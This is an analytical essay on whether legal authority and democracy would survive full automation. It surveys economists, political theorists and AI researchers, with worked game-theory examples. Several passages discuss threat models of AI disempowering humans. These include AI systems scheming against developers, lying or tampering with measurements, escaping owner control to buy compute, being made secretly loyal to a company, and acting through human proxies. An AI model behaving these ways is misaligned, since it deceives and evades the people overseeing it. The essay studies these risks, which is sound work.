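Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, are more concerned with how citizens see each other than with what citizens can withhold. They think democracy's legitimacy rests partly on a belief that voters both contribute to the economy and benefit from it. Most democracies once restricted the vote to men who owned land. Autor and Thompson argue that US lawmakers still tend to treat working-age adults without jobs as undeserving and to impose punitive restrictions on them. Without a labour market, people would see most fellow citizens "as claimants but not as gainful contributors", and Autor and Thompson fear that such a democracy might not last long.

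This could explain why pensioners do well, since other people remember that they used to work. Citizens who had never worked might not get the same respect. But the American example shows only part of what Autor and Thompson fear. Legislators may treat jobless Americans harshly, but those Americans keep the right to vote. The example therefore supports the claim that a group's votes can lose influence more than the claim that the group will lose the right to vote.

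Autor and Thompson add that a crisis could come well before full automation if labour's share of income fell steeply over the next decade or two. Instead of a basic income, they prefer universal basic capital, which would give every person a meaningful stake in productive assets from birth. A basic income needs continuing political support, whereas a shareholder has property that somebody would have to take away. This fairly directly addresses the problem of the shifted burden, but the stakes would have to carry governance rights, and the rules would have to stop rich buyers from quickly acquiring them. If only recent and future generations received stakes, ownership would take several decades to spread.

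Acemoglu (2026), in *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, argues that citizens themselves can lose faith in democracy, whereas in his earlier model with Robinson they always want it and the danger comes from the elite. Dizikes (2026), in *Retooling to help democracy revive*, reports that industrial work and democratic participation expanded together in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. American middle-class incomes grew by 2.5% a year from the Second World War into the 1970s, but by only about 0.5% a year in recent decades, as companies moved production abroad and computers replaced many clerical and factory workers. Acemoglu thinks this alienated much of the working class from democratic institutions.

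Acemoglu was blunter in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, saying he did not think liberal democracy could continue if 50 to 70% of people became jobless and felt dispensable. This is a warning, not an estimate, and the historical evidence is mixed. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power. But about a quarter of American workers were unemployed that same year, and the United States remained a democracy.

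Acemoglu doesn't think democracy is doomed. He wants more redistribution, limits on the dominance of large technology companies, and "pro-worker AI", meaning tools that make workers more effective. If pro-worker AI worked, it would keep people necessary, so it would avoid full automation without showing that democracy could survive it.

### Would officials lose the ability to decide, or only the reason to decide for the public?

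Much of the case that legal authority becomes empty is about incentives. A government with a large income from AI and an army of obedient machines could do more than governments can now. Its authority would be real even if the public had lost control of it. The table sorts the main steps by what officials would lose and by whether the step requires AI systems with their own goals or property.

| Step | What officials would lose | Does it need AI systems with their own goals or property? |
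|---|---|---|
| AI profits replace taxes on work | A reason to serve the public | No |
| Machines replace soldiers and police | A reason to fear the public | No |
| AI companies influence the legislature | Some willingness to act against the companies | No |
| AI systems draft and interpret the law | Some ability to decide, if officials can't check the work | No |
| Rival countries automate faster | Some ability to choose a slower course | No |
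| AI systems outbid people for land and energy | Possibly much of their control over the economy | Usually yes |

Where officials lose only an incentive, elections could supply another, because politicians need votes even if the state doesn't need anyone's work. The argument therefore succeeds only if ending the state's dependence on work also weakens politicians' dependence on votes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen: governments would lose less by taking away civil liberties, AI-made culture could make voters easier to manipulate, and citizens would find it harder to understand and criticise what the government did. These are all plausible, but none follows automatically from automation, so this is probably the weakest step in the argument.

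Duvenaud would take little comfort in the distinction between ability and incentive. He says it "doesn't really matter" whether humans or AI systems are in control at the top, and he would be more afraid of a human government that didn't need him than of a machine government that did. This makes sense if the only concern is how well people are likely to live, but the difference matters for legal authority, because a judge who can still overrule a minister might protect people the minister has no use for.

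Competition between countries could take away a government's real ability to choose, but only if it were severe. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, doubted that it would be severe enough to force a prime minister to end people's political freedoms, particularly while those people still had substantial wealth. Duvenaud agreed that governments might see the danger and coordinate to avoid it, but argued that they might not do so in time.

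Kulveit and colleagues write that the process doesn't need any deliberate action by AI systems. The table mostly supports them, but their larger conclusion, that humanity as a whole loses influence, is harder to reach this way. If people own all the AI systems, then people also own the money the systems earn and hold the political power it buys. The likely result is that power is concentrated in a few owners. For humanity as a whole to lose influence, those owners must lose control too. The paper mentions AI systems that command a growing share of resources, and some that might "effectively own themselves".

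Companies could provide a halfway stage, since they can already own property. If AI systems ran a company completely and its shareholders never intervened, the shareholders would keep formal authority while the AI systems had the real authority, without any change in the law. But a legislature or court would normally have to recognise ownership by the AI systems themselves, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting such ownership.

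Duvenaud doubts that such a restriction could last, because AI systems would become the most productive members of society and many people would grow attached to them. He cites the public outcry that OpenAI felt unable to ignore in 2025, when it tried to retire its chatbot model GPT-4o. But wanting to keep a chatbot does not imply wanting it to own land. Duvenaud calls the fate of human property rights one of the "fuzzier parts" of his account and accepts that people might keep collecting a small share of the machine economy's income forever. If that economy were hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, even a small share could make everyone rich, provided it was divided widely and courts could still enforce people's claims to it.

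## The view that law holds because people expect it to be obeyed

Bailiffs, banks and land registries act on a court's ruling largely because they expect everyone else to act on it too. Some political theorists think most legal authority rests on such expectations. If they are right, who produces the wealth matters less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, because people could go on obeying courts and legislatures even after AI came to produce it.

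### Hume on opinion

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why the many submit so easily to the few. He reasoned that the governed always have more force on their side, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". He wrote that a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but had to persuade his own guards.

Hume had three opinions in mind: that government is useful, that these particular rulers have a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. He thought fear was secondary. A tyrant has only one man's strength, and people fear him mainly because they presume that others will obey him.

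In another essay, Hume observed that a sultan could take any individual's life and fortune but could not impose a new tax, while a French king could tax as he pleased but would have found it dangerous to attack individuals. Both rulers had armies, so force alone doesn't easily explain why their powers had different limits.

Hume also denied that property is the foundation of all government. He wrote that power and wealth could stay in different hands "for several ages", chiefly where the constitution gave a rich class no share in government. A member of that class would have no pretext for giving orders, and the public would not support him if he tried. But if the constitution gave the class even a small share, its members could easily stretch their authority until their power matched their property, as Hume thought the House of Commons had done.

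Under full automation, this reasoning applies differently to AI systems and to their owners. AI systems that earned most of the income but could not vote or hold office would resemble the rich class with no share in government. Their human owners can vote, stand for office and pay for campaigns, so they would resemble the Commons. Hume's essay is therefore more reassuring about rule by AI systems than about rule by their owners.

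### Weingast's coordination game

Opinion restrains a ruler only if people act on it together. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, used game theory to explain when they would. He treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens in different positions. Everyone has a reason to resist a ruler who wrongs them all, but a ruler who wrongs only one group can stay in power if the other groups decide that it doesn't concern them.

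A small version of the game, with illustrative numbers, has a ruler and two groups, A and B. Holding office is worth 3 units to the ruler, and each group has 10 if he leaves it alone. If he takes from a group, it loses 4 and he gains 3, because confiscation wastes 1. A group that resists loses 1. If both groups resist, the ruler's attempt fails and he loses office, but if only one resists, he succeeds.

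When the ruler takes from A, the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order, are:

| | B accepts | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 6, 6, 10 | 6, 6, 9 |
| **A resists** | 6, 5, 10 | 0, 9, 9 |

B does better by accepting, whatever A does. A would get 5 by resisting alone and 6 by giving in, so it gives in. The ruler gets 6, twice what he would get by respecting A's rights.

The problem is easier if he takes from both groups at once. Each group then gets 9 if both resist and 6 if both accept, so each is willing to resist if it trusts the other to do the same.

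B has a reason to help A if the game repeats and A will defend B later only if B defends A now. Let r be the chance, in each later period, that the ruler takes from B once the groups have stopped defending each other. If B gives the next period a weight β of 0.9, as in the earlier worked example, the future losses that it avoids by helping are worth

4r × β/(1 − β) = 36r

Helping lowers B's payoff by 1, so B helps if r is above 1/36, or about 3%. A patient group will therefore help even if it has only a slight fear of being next. If the ruler expects both groups to reason this way, he leaves them alone, and nobody has to resist. Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing, because the ruler respects it out of self-interest.

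#### What the law adds

The groups must also agree on when to act. If A considers a new tax an outrage and B considers it routine, neither can count on the other. A public rule, such as one forbidding the king to tax without Parliament's consent, gives both groups the same signal. Weingast applies his framework to the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

Game theorists call such a rule a focal point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Myerson argues in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* that political institutions in general rest on focal points. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) extend the idea in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* to order among ordinary citizens, who can punish a rule-breaker without a central enforcer by refusing to deal with him or damaging his reputation. In their model, this works only if some institution states the rules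 in a way that is clear, stable, open and general.

Officials can also coordinate. Dragu and Polborn argue that if everyone knows the gist of human rights law, and knows that everyone else knows it, each administrator can better predict whether colleagues will refuse an unlawful order. This gives law some force that doesn't depend on citizens' economic output but does depend on people staffing the state.

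A clear rule isn't enough if the ruler can find an ally. Suppose that in every period he takes three units from A and gives one of them to B, and B trusts him never to turn on it. B then has 11 units and no reason to help A. Something similar happened in the American South. The Fifteenth Amendment was public and fairly clear, but most white voters elsewhere had little fear of losing their own votes, and after 1877 the federal government largely stopped enforcing it.

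### Why owners need courts

The strongest part of the case for legal authority may be that wealth depends on it. If a woman owns a fifth of a company that runs AI data centres, for example, her holding is an entry in a register. It has value because a court would stop the managers from issuing themselves a billion new shares or moving the profits to a company of their own. The company exists because a government registered it. It holds title to land, a contract for electricity, a loan secured on its chips, and rights over its models, which a thief could copy in an afternoon.

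The owner could not defend any of these claims by force. If courts stopped recognising them, the engineers and guards inside the building would have more control over the machines than she did. Much of the de facto power in the thought experiment therefore consists of de jure claims, and an owner who helped to destroy the courts' authority would put her own fortune at risk. This is true however little human labour is worth.

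But she needs courts to uphold property, and she may also want them to strike down a tax. She also has no need to defy a legislature that her lobbyists have already persuaded. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) describes a general problem for elites: they want to deter the state from abusing its power, but they rely on it to discipline members who break ranks. Owners of AI companies might therefore want courts that could overrule any one of them but not all of them together.

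#### Could people live on their property?

If property law held, people could in principle live well without work, as retirees already do on savings, investments and public pensions. The rest of society could also easily kill any individual and take his house, yet most people don't live in fear of this because a legal order protects them. Defenders of legal authority can argue that people might live beside much more capable AI systems under the same legal protection, and trade their land, businesses and investments for what the machines produce.

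But workers who expect to retire fear being next, which is the same fear that makes B help A. AI systems would not grow old and might not have this fear. A less comforting comparison is with chimpanzees, which could not have set up any legal mechanism that kept people out of their forests.

People could also lose most of their influence without anyone breaking the law. Suppose AI systems could own property, and humans began with 99% of all wealth and earned 5% a year on it while the AI systems earned 10%. If both sides reinvested everything, the human share would fall to 1% after about 200 years. Humans would by then be thousands of times richer than at the start, so they would be disempowered only relative to the AI systems, and their lives might be pleasant. But they would still depend on the law to protect them from owners with 99 times their wealth.

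### Giving AI systems something to lose

*How to Count AIs* makes a proposal that might give AI systems their own reasons to support the law. The proposal centers on the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI systems run but identifiable humans own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each would have a secure digital certificate, and a bank or supplier could use a public registry to check within a fraction of a second which A-corp an AI agent represented and what the agent was authorized to do.

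The proposal relies on AI systems needing money and computing power for almost any goal. If a system holds them through an A-corp, a court can fine the company, confiscate its assets or dissolve it. Sellers of computing power would also prefer to deal with A-corps, because they could sue one that didn't pay. An AI system that had escaped its owner's control would have trouble buying the chips it needed to run. Most of this pressure would come from ordinary businesses refusing to deal with such a system, much as Hadfield and Weingast describe.

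Relying on businesses to turn away anonymous AI agents leaves gaps. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI, and a money launderer may prefer an anonymous partner. To address these gaps, the proposal would require AI agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check their credentials. Businesses that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused.

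A-corps that profited from trade might also act together against any A-corp that threatened the legal order. This would be Weingast's game with AI companies in place of citizens. Humans would keep their votes, so they could tax A-corps to fund a basic income, keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it built up a record of trustworthiness. People may work less when the state takes more of their pay, but an AI system may have no use for leisure, so the tax might do less economic damage than a tax on people.

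The registry would make machines easier to tax, since somebody has to report the income and A-corps would be visible to the state. The proposal is weaker politically. A-corps would have good reason to defend contracts and property, but no obvious reason to defend human votes or a tax on themselves. They might also have less to lose than it first appears, because a human owner could take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. The AI systems running it would have a stake only if owners chose to leave them one. *How to Count AIs* suggests that owners might do so by letting the systems use some assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary.

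### Elections as a response to economic shocks

Voters may not need to defend the constitution if politicians respond to their problems early enough. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, calls this the "re-equilibrating" role of elections. Politicians who want to win have a reason to address new economic problems, so he thinks AI could polarise rich democracies without necessarily eroding their institutions. He is more worried about poorer countries, particularly those with weak democratic mechanisms.

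The twentieth century gives this argument some support. In the North Atlantic economies, the Gini coefficient fell from around 0.5 or higher in the late nineteenth century to about 0.3 by the mid-twentieth. Democratic governments built welfare states and broke up monopolies, and conservative and socialist parties both came to accept competitive markets with social insurance.

But employers needed workers throughout this period. Boix notes that businesses gained from a healthy, well-trained workforce, so they had a reason to tolerate a welfare state. The early factories, by contrast, employed unskilled workers at low wages, and the resulting inequality and conflict meant that at most well-off men could vote. This history doesn't show which gains workers won with their votes and which they won because employers needed them.

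In Boix's account, the rich accept democracy when they expect to lose less in elections than they would by imposing another regime. Inequality makes them less willing, because the majority will want to tax them more. Growth makes them more willing, which fits the earlier point that very rich people might not fight hard over a tax they would barely notice.

Boix adds that owners accept democracy more readily when a government can't reach their assets. An AI company that could move its profits abroad would have little reason to overthrow a legislature that taxed those profits. Democracy might then survive partly because the government couldn't collect the tax. Data centres are harder to move than profits, so a tax on the buildings or their electricity might raise more, but it would also give owners a stronger reason to fight.

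### When resistance costs the ruler little

Weingast's ruler respects the law because joint resistance would certainly remove him. Suppose instead that resistance succeeds only with probability s. If he takes from A and both groups resist, he can expect 6(1 − s), while he gets 3 if he respects the law. Resistance therefore deters him only if s is above one half.

Strikes and tax refusal are much of the reason s is high today, and under full automation neither would hurt a government much. If s fell from 90% to 40%, the ruler could expect 3.6 from breaking the law and would break it. A would still rather resist alongside B than give in, but would submit if s fell below 25%. If s were between 25% and 50%, the law would no longer restrain the ruler, but it could still lead his victims to resist him together.

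Shared expectations can't fix this on their own, because they help people act together but don't increase the harm those people do to a ruler when they act. Marletta argues more generally in *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown* that a constitution stops coordinating people once its main actors no longer expect to gain by complying.

Fergusson, Mejia and colleagues (2023), in *Constitutions and Order*, model what rulers pay to avoid rebellion. Whoever wins power offers the loser a share of income on condition that the loser doesn't rebel, and the offer is larger when rebellion is cheaper. If the winner already knows how income will be divided, the smallest payment that prevents a rebellion is

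payment = s(1 − y) − (1 − s)k

where y is the loser's share of national income, s is now the chance that a rebellion succeeds and takes everything, and k is the punishment if it fails. Suppose k is a tenth of national income and s is 30%. Citizens who earn half of national income would get a payment of 8%. If automation cut their earnings to zero, they would have less to lose from rebelling, and the payment would rise to 23%. But if machines also cut the chance of success to 5%, the ruler could pay nothing. The outcome depends heavily on whether people lose their jobs before they lose their ability to threaten the state.

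Fergusson and his coauthors developed the model to explain a puzzle in Colombian law. The 1980 penal code punished an armed attempt to overthrow the government with only three to six years in prison, whereas the first US Congress prescribed death for treason. The lenient tradition goes back to the 1863 constitution. Fergusson and his coauthors argue that the weaker party could not trust promises about how income would be shared, so light punishment for rebellion reassured it that the winners would have to keep sharing it. The people who write a constitution can therefore deliberately preserve the losers' leverage. Fergusson and his coauthors think it highly plausible that this leniency led to more civil conflict in Colombia.

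#### Where new leverage might come from

Wider ownership is one possible replacement for the strike. If most people owned part of the machine economy, a ruler who seized one group's shares would make every other shareholder more afraid of being next, and this fear is what unites the groups in Weingast's account. But shareholders' rights have force only while courts uphold them, so wider ownership would give more people a reason to resist without necessarily giving them a new way to hurt the ruler.

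Defenders can also hope that AI systems trained to follow the law would refuse illegal orders, as Dragu and Polborn's administrators might. Human officials, while they remain, may also refuse because they expect a lawful government to return and worry about having to answer to it. If enough officials expect this, they help to make it happen. Similarly, a widespread belief that the courts had lost their power could cause them to lose it.

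Divisions among the powerful may be the best answer, because they would survive the end of human labour. Wallis and North (2013) deny that enforcing rules requires an overwhelming ability to coerce. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that even a strong leader needs a court or council where his supporters can judge how he treats them. Supporters take risks for a leader because they expect a reward, and he may be tempted to withhold it once he has won. If they can tell each other how he has treated them and desert him together, they have reason to believe his promises, so he can recruit them more easily.

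A president in an automated economy might depend in this way on a chip maker, an electricity company and two or three AI companies. Any of them could do serious damage by withdrawing its services, so he would have reason to keep a court they trusted. The court would not necessarily protect anyone else. From 1688, English landowners used Parliament to limit the crown, but most British adults could not vote until 1918.

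## The view that offices survive but serve a few people

Some AI researchers expect that under full automation, presidents, ministers and company directors would keep their legal powers and could still use them, but most citizens would lose any influence over how those powers are used. This is roughly the position most people had under the English constitution after 1688. These researchers agree with Kulveit and his coauthors that citizens would lose their leverage, but doubt that the officeholders would lose control too.

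### Why leaders and owners might keep control

Davidson (2025) makes this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that a state has less reason to look after people whose work it doesn't need, an idea some writers call the "intelligence curse". But he thinks the power citizens lost would go to a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials. He doubts they would then lose it unless AI systems were misaligned.

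Davidson's economic argument is that income from machines goes to their owners, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, they might not save much. Anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI worker, so competition could push its pay down to roughly the cost of running it. If AI systems still earned more than that, governments could tax away over half of it. A critic objected that, by this reasoning, companies could never grow, since competition pushes their revenue towards their costs. In practice, some companies earn more, invest it and gain a lasting lead. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall to running costs, but thought they might come close.

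Davidson's political argument depends on how few people run the leading states and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen. If AI is aligned, each of them can ask it where current policies are heading and get a truthful answer. Leaders who learned that they were about to lose control would have a strong selfish reason to stop, and would need to reach an agreement with only a few others. Davidson compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but can punish the other side's cheating later.

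Suppose, with invented numbers, that two governments each get 3 units a year as long as both limit what they hand over to AI systems. A government that races ahead alone gets 4 for one year. The other then races too, and both get 1 a year from then on. If β is again the weight on the next period, restraint is worth 3/(1 − β) and racing is worth 4 + β/(1 − β). Restraint is better whenever β is above one third, so even rather impatient governments would cooperate. But if a one-year lead let the racing government win for good and keep getting 4, racing would be worth 4/(1 − β), which is more than restraint is worth however patient the government is. Davidson's optimism therefore requires that nobody can win the race in a single move.

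He guesses that, if people solve alignment, everyone being disempowered is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The estimate is rough, and he says his notes come from a couple of days' thought.

Davidson also wrote out the best case he could against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of people whose agreement mattered. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings and eventually believe their own marketing. Countries can't properly check whether a rival's AI will keep a promise, because they would need access to training data and code that the rival wants to keep secret. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful where people can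 check it, and the habit might carry over to other questions. Company staff would also want truthful AI for their own use.

In this story, the checks and balances of democratic government make it harder for leaders to coordinate, because each veto point that protects citizens also adds somebody who must agree before a country can leave a harmful race. Davidson expects power to be held by fewer people than in his story, which would make agreement easier. This is part of why he thinks leaders would keep control.

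### Whom the government's AI would obey

Kulveit replied to Davidson by asking why formal power would keep turning into real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that began collecting customs around the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the duties and could spend the proceeds. The king now has neither power. Kulveit suggested that people might likewise receive income from machines in name but have very little say in how it was used.

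He also posed a dilemma about whether AI systems working for the US government would be loyal to the state as an institution or to particular people, such as the president. If they were loyal to the institution, officials would approve decisions they hadn't really made. If they were loyal to the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asked in return why officials wouldn't see their own irrelevance coming and change the systems' goals, and why AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

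The answer to Davidson's question about goals depends on who may change them. If the president can change them alone, loyalty to the institution can quickly become loyalty to him. If the president, Congress and a court must all agree, no single official could easily capture the systems, but the officials might not agree on a correction in time.

The history of the monarchy may not help Kulveit much. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that English kings lost power through force and the threat of it. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. On this reading, the kings lost to rivals who were prepared to fight them for power, which is closer to an AI takeover than to a gradual drift.

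Another of the paper's authors argued that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power followed by AI control of everything they had. Leaders who refused might fall behind those who accepted. Agreement could also fail because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperating. Davidson answered that such a leader could hand control to AI that represented the leader's interests. His opponent replied that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI, in which case competition could stop people from using it even if they knew how to build it. Their disagreement is therefore partly about a technical question, because leaders have little reason to accept the bargain if safe AI works about as well as unsafe AI.

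### Three conditions for human control

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, also thinks that Kulveit and his coauthors have a better argument for power concentration than for the disempowerment of everyone. He expects three conditions to hold, though he is not certain of any of them:

- **No egregious lying by AI.** Developers who want to can prevent AI systems from telling outrageous lies or tampering with measurements. Roger put the chance that AI able to replace people would scheme, or secretly work against its developers, at perhaps 20%. Even without scheming, he saw perhaps a 10% chance of serious lying or tampering. Together these give about a 28% chance that the condition fails.
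- **No strong AI rights before alignment.** No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems rights like those of people, especially property rights, until it is fairly confident that they share human values. AI systems might run whole companies, but people would own the profits.
- **No hot global war.** Leaders don't come to think that a war with a good chance of destroying humanity, or one that consumes all its resources forever, is worth fighting.

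Roger argues that if all three hold, owners will know what their AI systems are doing and can redirect them. Politicians will know the effects of the government's AI, even if they can't follow how it works, and can change it if the effects are terrible.

Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's coauthors, mostly accepted the conditions but thought that serious disempowerment could occur without any of them fully failing. He expected that people could prevent egregious lying, but thought that much of the harm from bad business practices and mass manipulation came from ruthless optimisation and misleading uses of true facts. He also agreed about war, but noted that the prospect of war alone could push countries into dangerous choices.

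Douglas agreed that AI systems may have no rights in law, but disagreed that they would have none in practice. Companies and governments will have strong reasons to let AI systems make decisions, and people will find it hard to supervise the results. He expects the condition that AI systems lack rights to matter most and to start breaking down first. For example, the trustees of a pension fund might keep the legal right to make every investment decision while approving ten thousand AI proposals a day. An AI system might also act through a willing person who lent it a bank account and a legal identity.

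This gap between formal and real authority matters, but delegation alone doesn't prove that the trustees have lost control. If they could quickly replace the AI system at little cost, they would still have a good deal of real authority. They would lose it if they could no longer tell when to dismiss the system, or if dismissing it would ruin the fund.

### Seeing a harm and stopping it

Douglas doubted that owners know much even now. He said he had little idea what his own shares were doing, and that many chief executives don't seem to understand most of what happens in their companies. Roger agreed, but pointed out that companies still serve their shareholders fairly well, which is why people are happy to buy shares. He expected the same of AI-run companies, with most of the surplus going to their owners.

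Douglas had a better argument about competition. A chief executive can close a department whose work they dislike, but if every company in the industry is doing the same thing to survive, closing it only hands its business to a rival. Each executive may see the harm and still be unable to stop it. A legislature can solve this problem within one country by using its legal authority to bind all the companies at once, which private power can't do. It is much less able to do so if the rivals are abroad.

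Douglas thought that politicians, too, often leave bad systems in place. Some already preside over terrible living conditions because of incentives within their parties, between parties and between states. Roger replied that extreme cases should be easy to campaign against. If people were starving while the government built gold statues of AI gods, a candidate who promised to stop ought to win. He asked for a simple story in which each step was plausible and AI systems ended up in charge, instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. Davidson's story comes fairly close, but its more convincing version relies on AI that is somewhat misaligned.

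Roger seems to have the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. Governments that leave their citizens in poverty show that officials can ignore other people's suffering, often while living well themselves. This is evidence for power concentration. To show that everyone would lose control, Douglas needs cases in which leaders fail to prevent harm to themselves. Such cases are most likely to come from international competition. Another participant offered the example of climate change, on which governments have done too little despite detailed scientific warnings, though Roger doubted that the scientific outlook was as bleak as this implied.

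### Why officials and owners might abandon everyone else

If a few people keep control, what happens to everyone else depends on how those few use it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a pessimistic scenario. He presents it as a tail risk, one that may be unlikely but would be extremely bad, and says that AI could instead bring abundance and freedom.

Carvalho argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because riots and strikes threatened their safety and interrupted production. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he also argues that elites needed the workers. AI could end that need, while surveillance and immersive virtual worlds could reduce the danger of revolt. Elites would then gain by dismantling public education, healthcare, pensions and unemployment insurance, and would have no material reason to support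 a basic income.

Carvalho thinks even feudalism bound the classes together more closely than a society where elites own capable robots would. A lord depended on a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and many others, and custom gave him obligations to them. An owner of capable robots could live apart from everybody else, and might gradually stop sharing a national identity with them or feeling much sympathy for them. So Carvalho doubts that elites' moral commitment to democracy would save it.

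Separation would also make taxes harder to collect. Suppose a family owns a car factory. The family sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners, and the state can tax these transactions. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and did its housework, there would be no sales or wages to tax. A legislature could still tax the factory or the land, but somebody would have to value them.

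One objection is that generosity would be cheap. If national income grew a hundredfold, public spending that now takes 30% of income would take only 0.3%. Carvalho has a partial answer, because he doesn't expect such growth in this scenario. Measured output might even shrink as rich families stopped buying things from other people. But this answer requires the rich to withdraw from the market almost completely, and they might not want to. His argument also works better for new benefits than for existing ones, because people with no reason to introduce a basic income might also have no reason to fight voters over their pensions.

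Elections could survive because elites find them useful. Carvalho notes that some theorists see them as a way for elite factions to take turns in office. He fears that AI could unite the factions around the same interests, and that they might then abolish elections. If the factions remained rivals, they would have reason to keep elections, and he suggests that ordinary citizens may need the support of one faction against another.

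#### When the owners can strike

Carvalho describes another way legal authority could come to serve a few people. The government wants rapid AI development, so it exempts AI companies from some ordinary laws, pays for part of their work and protects their secrets. Eventually the government and the companies become hard to separate. As tax revenue from wages falls, the government has to negotiate with the companies over new taxes, and they gain influence over how the government spends the money. The companies could also punish an opponent, or a foreign country, by cutting off its access to AI, so the power to stop production would pass from workers to owners.

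Cheap AI would weaken this threat, because customers could switch suppliers. Carvalho thought cheap AI had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its inexpensive R1 model in January 2025. But it would not make workers necessary again, and he expects the winners would then be people who already have capital and connections, whether or not they own AI companies.

A few people can also control far more than they own. In one of Carvalho's examples, an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor can direct companies whose separate values add up to $300 billion. His share of their combined profits is only about 30%, because he effectively owns 51% of the first company, about 26% of each company in the second tier, and about 13%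 of each in the third. Wealth statistics would therefore understate his power. Carvalho wants competition authorities to measure this kind of control when they assess mergers.

He also proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did. This could reduce expertise and accountability, but he thinks AI will make human expertise less important in government than protecting citizens from a narrow elite. A lottery would stop that elite from choosing the candidates, though lobbyists could still approach the people selected.

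### Elections that settle the less important questions

In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a more comfortable version of the same loss. She doesn't expect countries like the United States to take away the vote. In her scenario, small groups within the parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to help choose the candidates, so the candidates approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

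This resembles a captured democracy, except that citizens get their way on income but on almost nothing else. It conflicts with Carvalho's scenario, in which welfare disappears. The difference is whether politicians still need votes. If they do, Hadshar's generous handouts seem more plausible than Carvalho's cuts, at least while the oligarchs can easily afford the handouts. But a later government that no longer needed votes could stop paying.

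Almost everyone outside the ruling group would lose influence, including many people who are powerful today, so they should have a reason to unite against it. Hadshar gives several reasons why they might not. Events could move too fast for people to follow without AI, and the AI they relied on might mislead them. They could no longer threaten to strike, and a small group could carry out enormous projects without the help of many others. But she also thinks AI tools could help the majority coordinate much faster than before.

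Hadshar also warns that a safeguard against one group can strengthen another. Audits could check whether a company had made its AI secretly loyal to the company, which would make a company coup harder. But the company might have intended to use that loyalty to switch off systems that a president was misusing. Closer government supervision of AI companies likewise makes a company coup less likely but government abuse easier.

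### A state too strong for citizens or too weak for companies

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) helps separate these dangers by applying Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor, in which a country stays free only while the state and society are about equally strong. A state that becomes too strong is a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses its people, while one that becomes too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect rights. The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly help one of them.

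AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It makes laws easier to enforce. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall a self-driving update that let cars roll slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Police usually overlook this when people do it, but regulators can detect every case when software is driving. If governments applied the same standard to people, laws that are tolerable because officials enforce them loosely could become oppressive. AI could also help private groups hide from the state behind complicated financial structures and false identities, or build organisations that outperform it.

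A more capable state would not necessarily favour the rich. Bullock and colleagues note that the US tax agency audits many low-paid workers who claim a tax credit, partly because its old software can handle only simple returns. With better AI, the agency could examine the complicated returns of the wealthy, but whether it did so would depend on who directed it.

The corridor is limited here because it puts everyone outside the government on the same side. After full automation, an AI company and a jobless citizen would have little in common. A government might watch every citizen closely while depending on three companies for its surveillance systems. It would then be despotic towards the citizens and absent towards the companies. Strengthening "society" against this government could make things worse if the companies got most of the extra strength.

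### What each author expects to survive

The table applies the three meanings of survival to these scenarios. The entries for Davidson and Roger assume that AI is reasonably well aligned.

| Author or scenario | Do the offices exist? | Do powerful people obey them? | Do they serve most people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Yes | Mostly, because officials keep real control | Doubtful |
| Roger | Yes | Mostly, if his three conditions hold | Doubtful |
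| Douglas | Yes | Less and less, as AI systems and competition drive decisions | Probably not |
| Hadshar | Yes, and elections continue | Not on the most important questions | With money, but not with influence |
| Carvalho's worst case | At first, but perhaps not for long | Less and less | No |
| Bullock and colleagues: state too strong | Yes | Usually | No |
| Bullock and colleagues: state too weak | Perhaps only in name | No | No |

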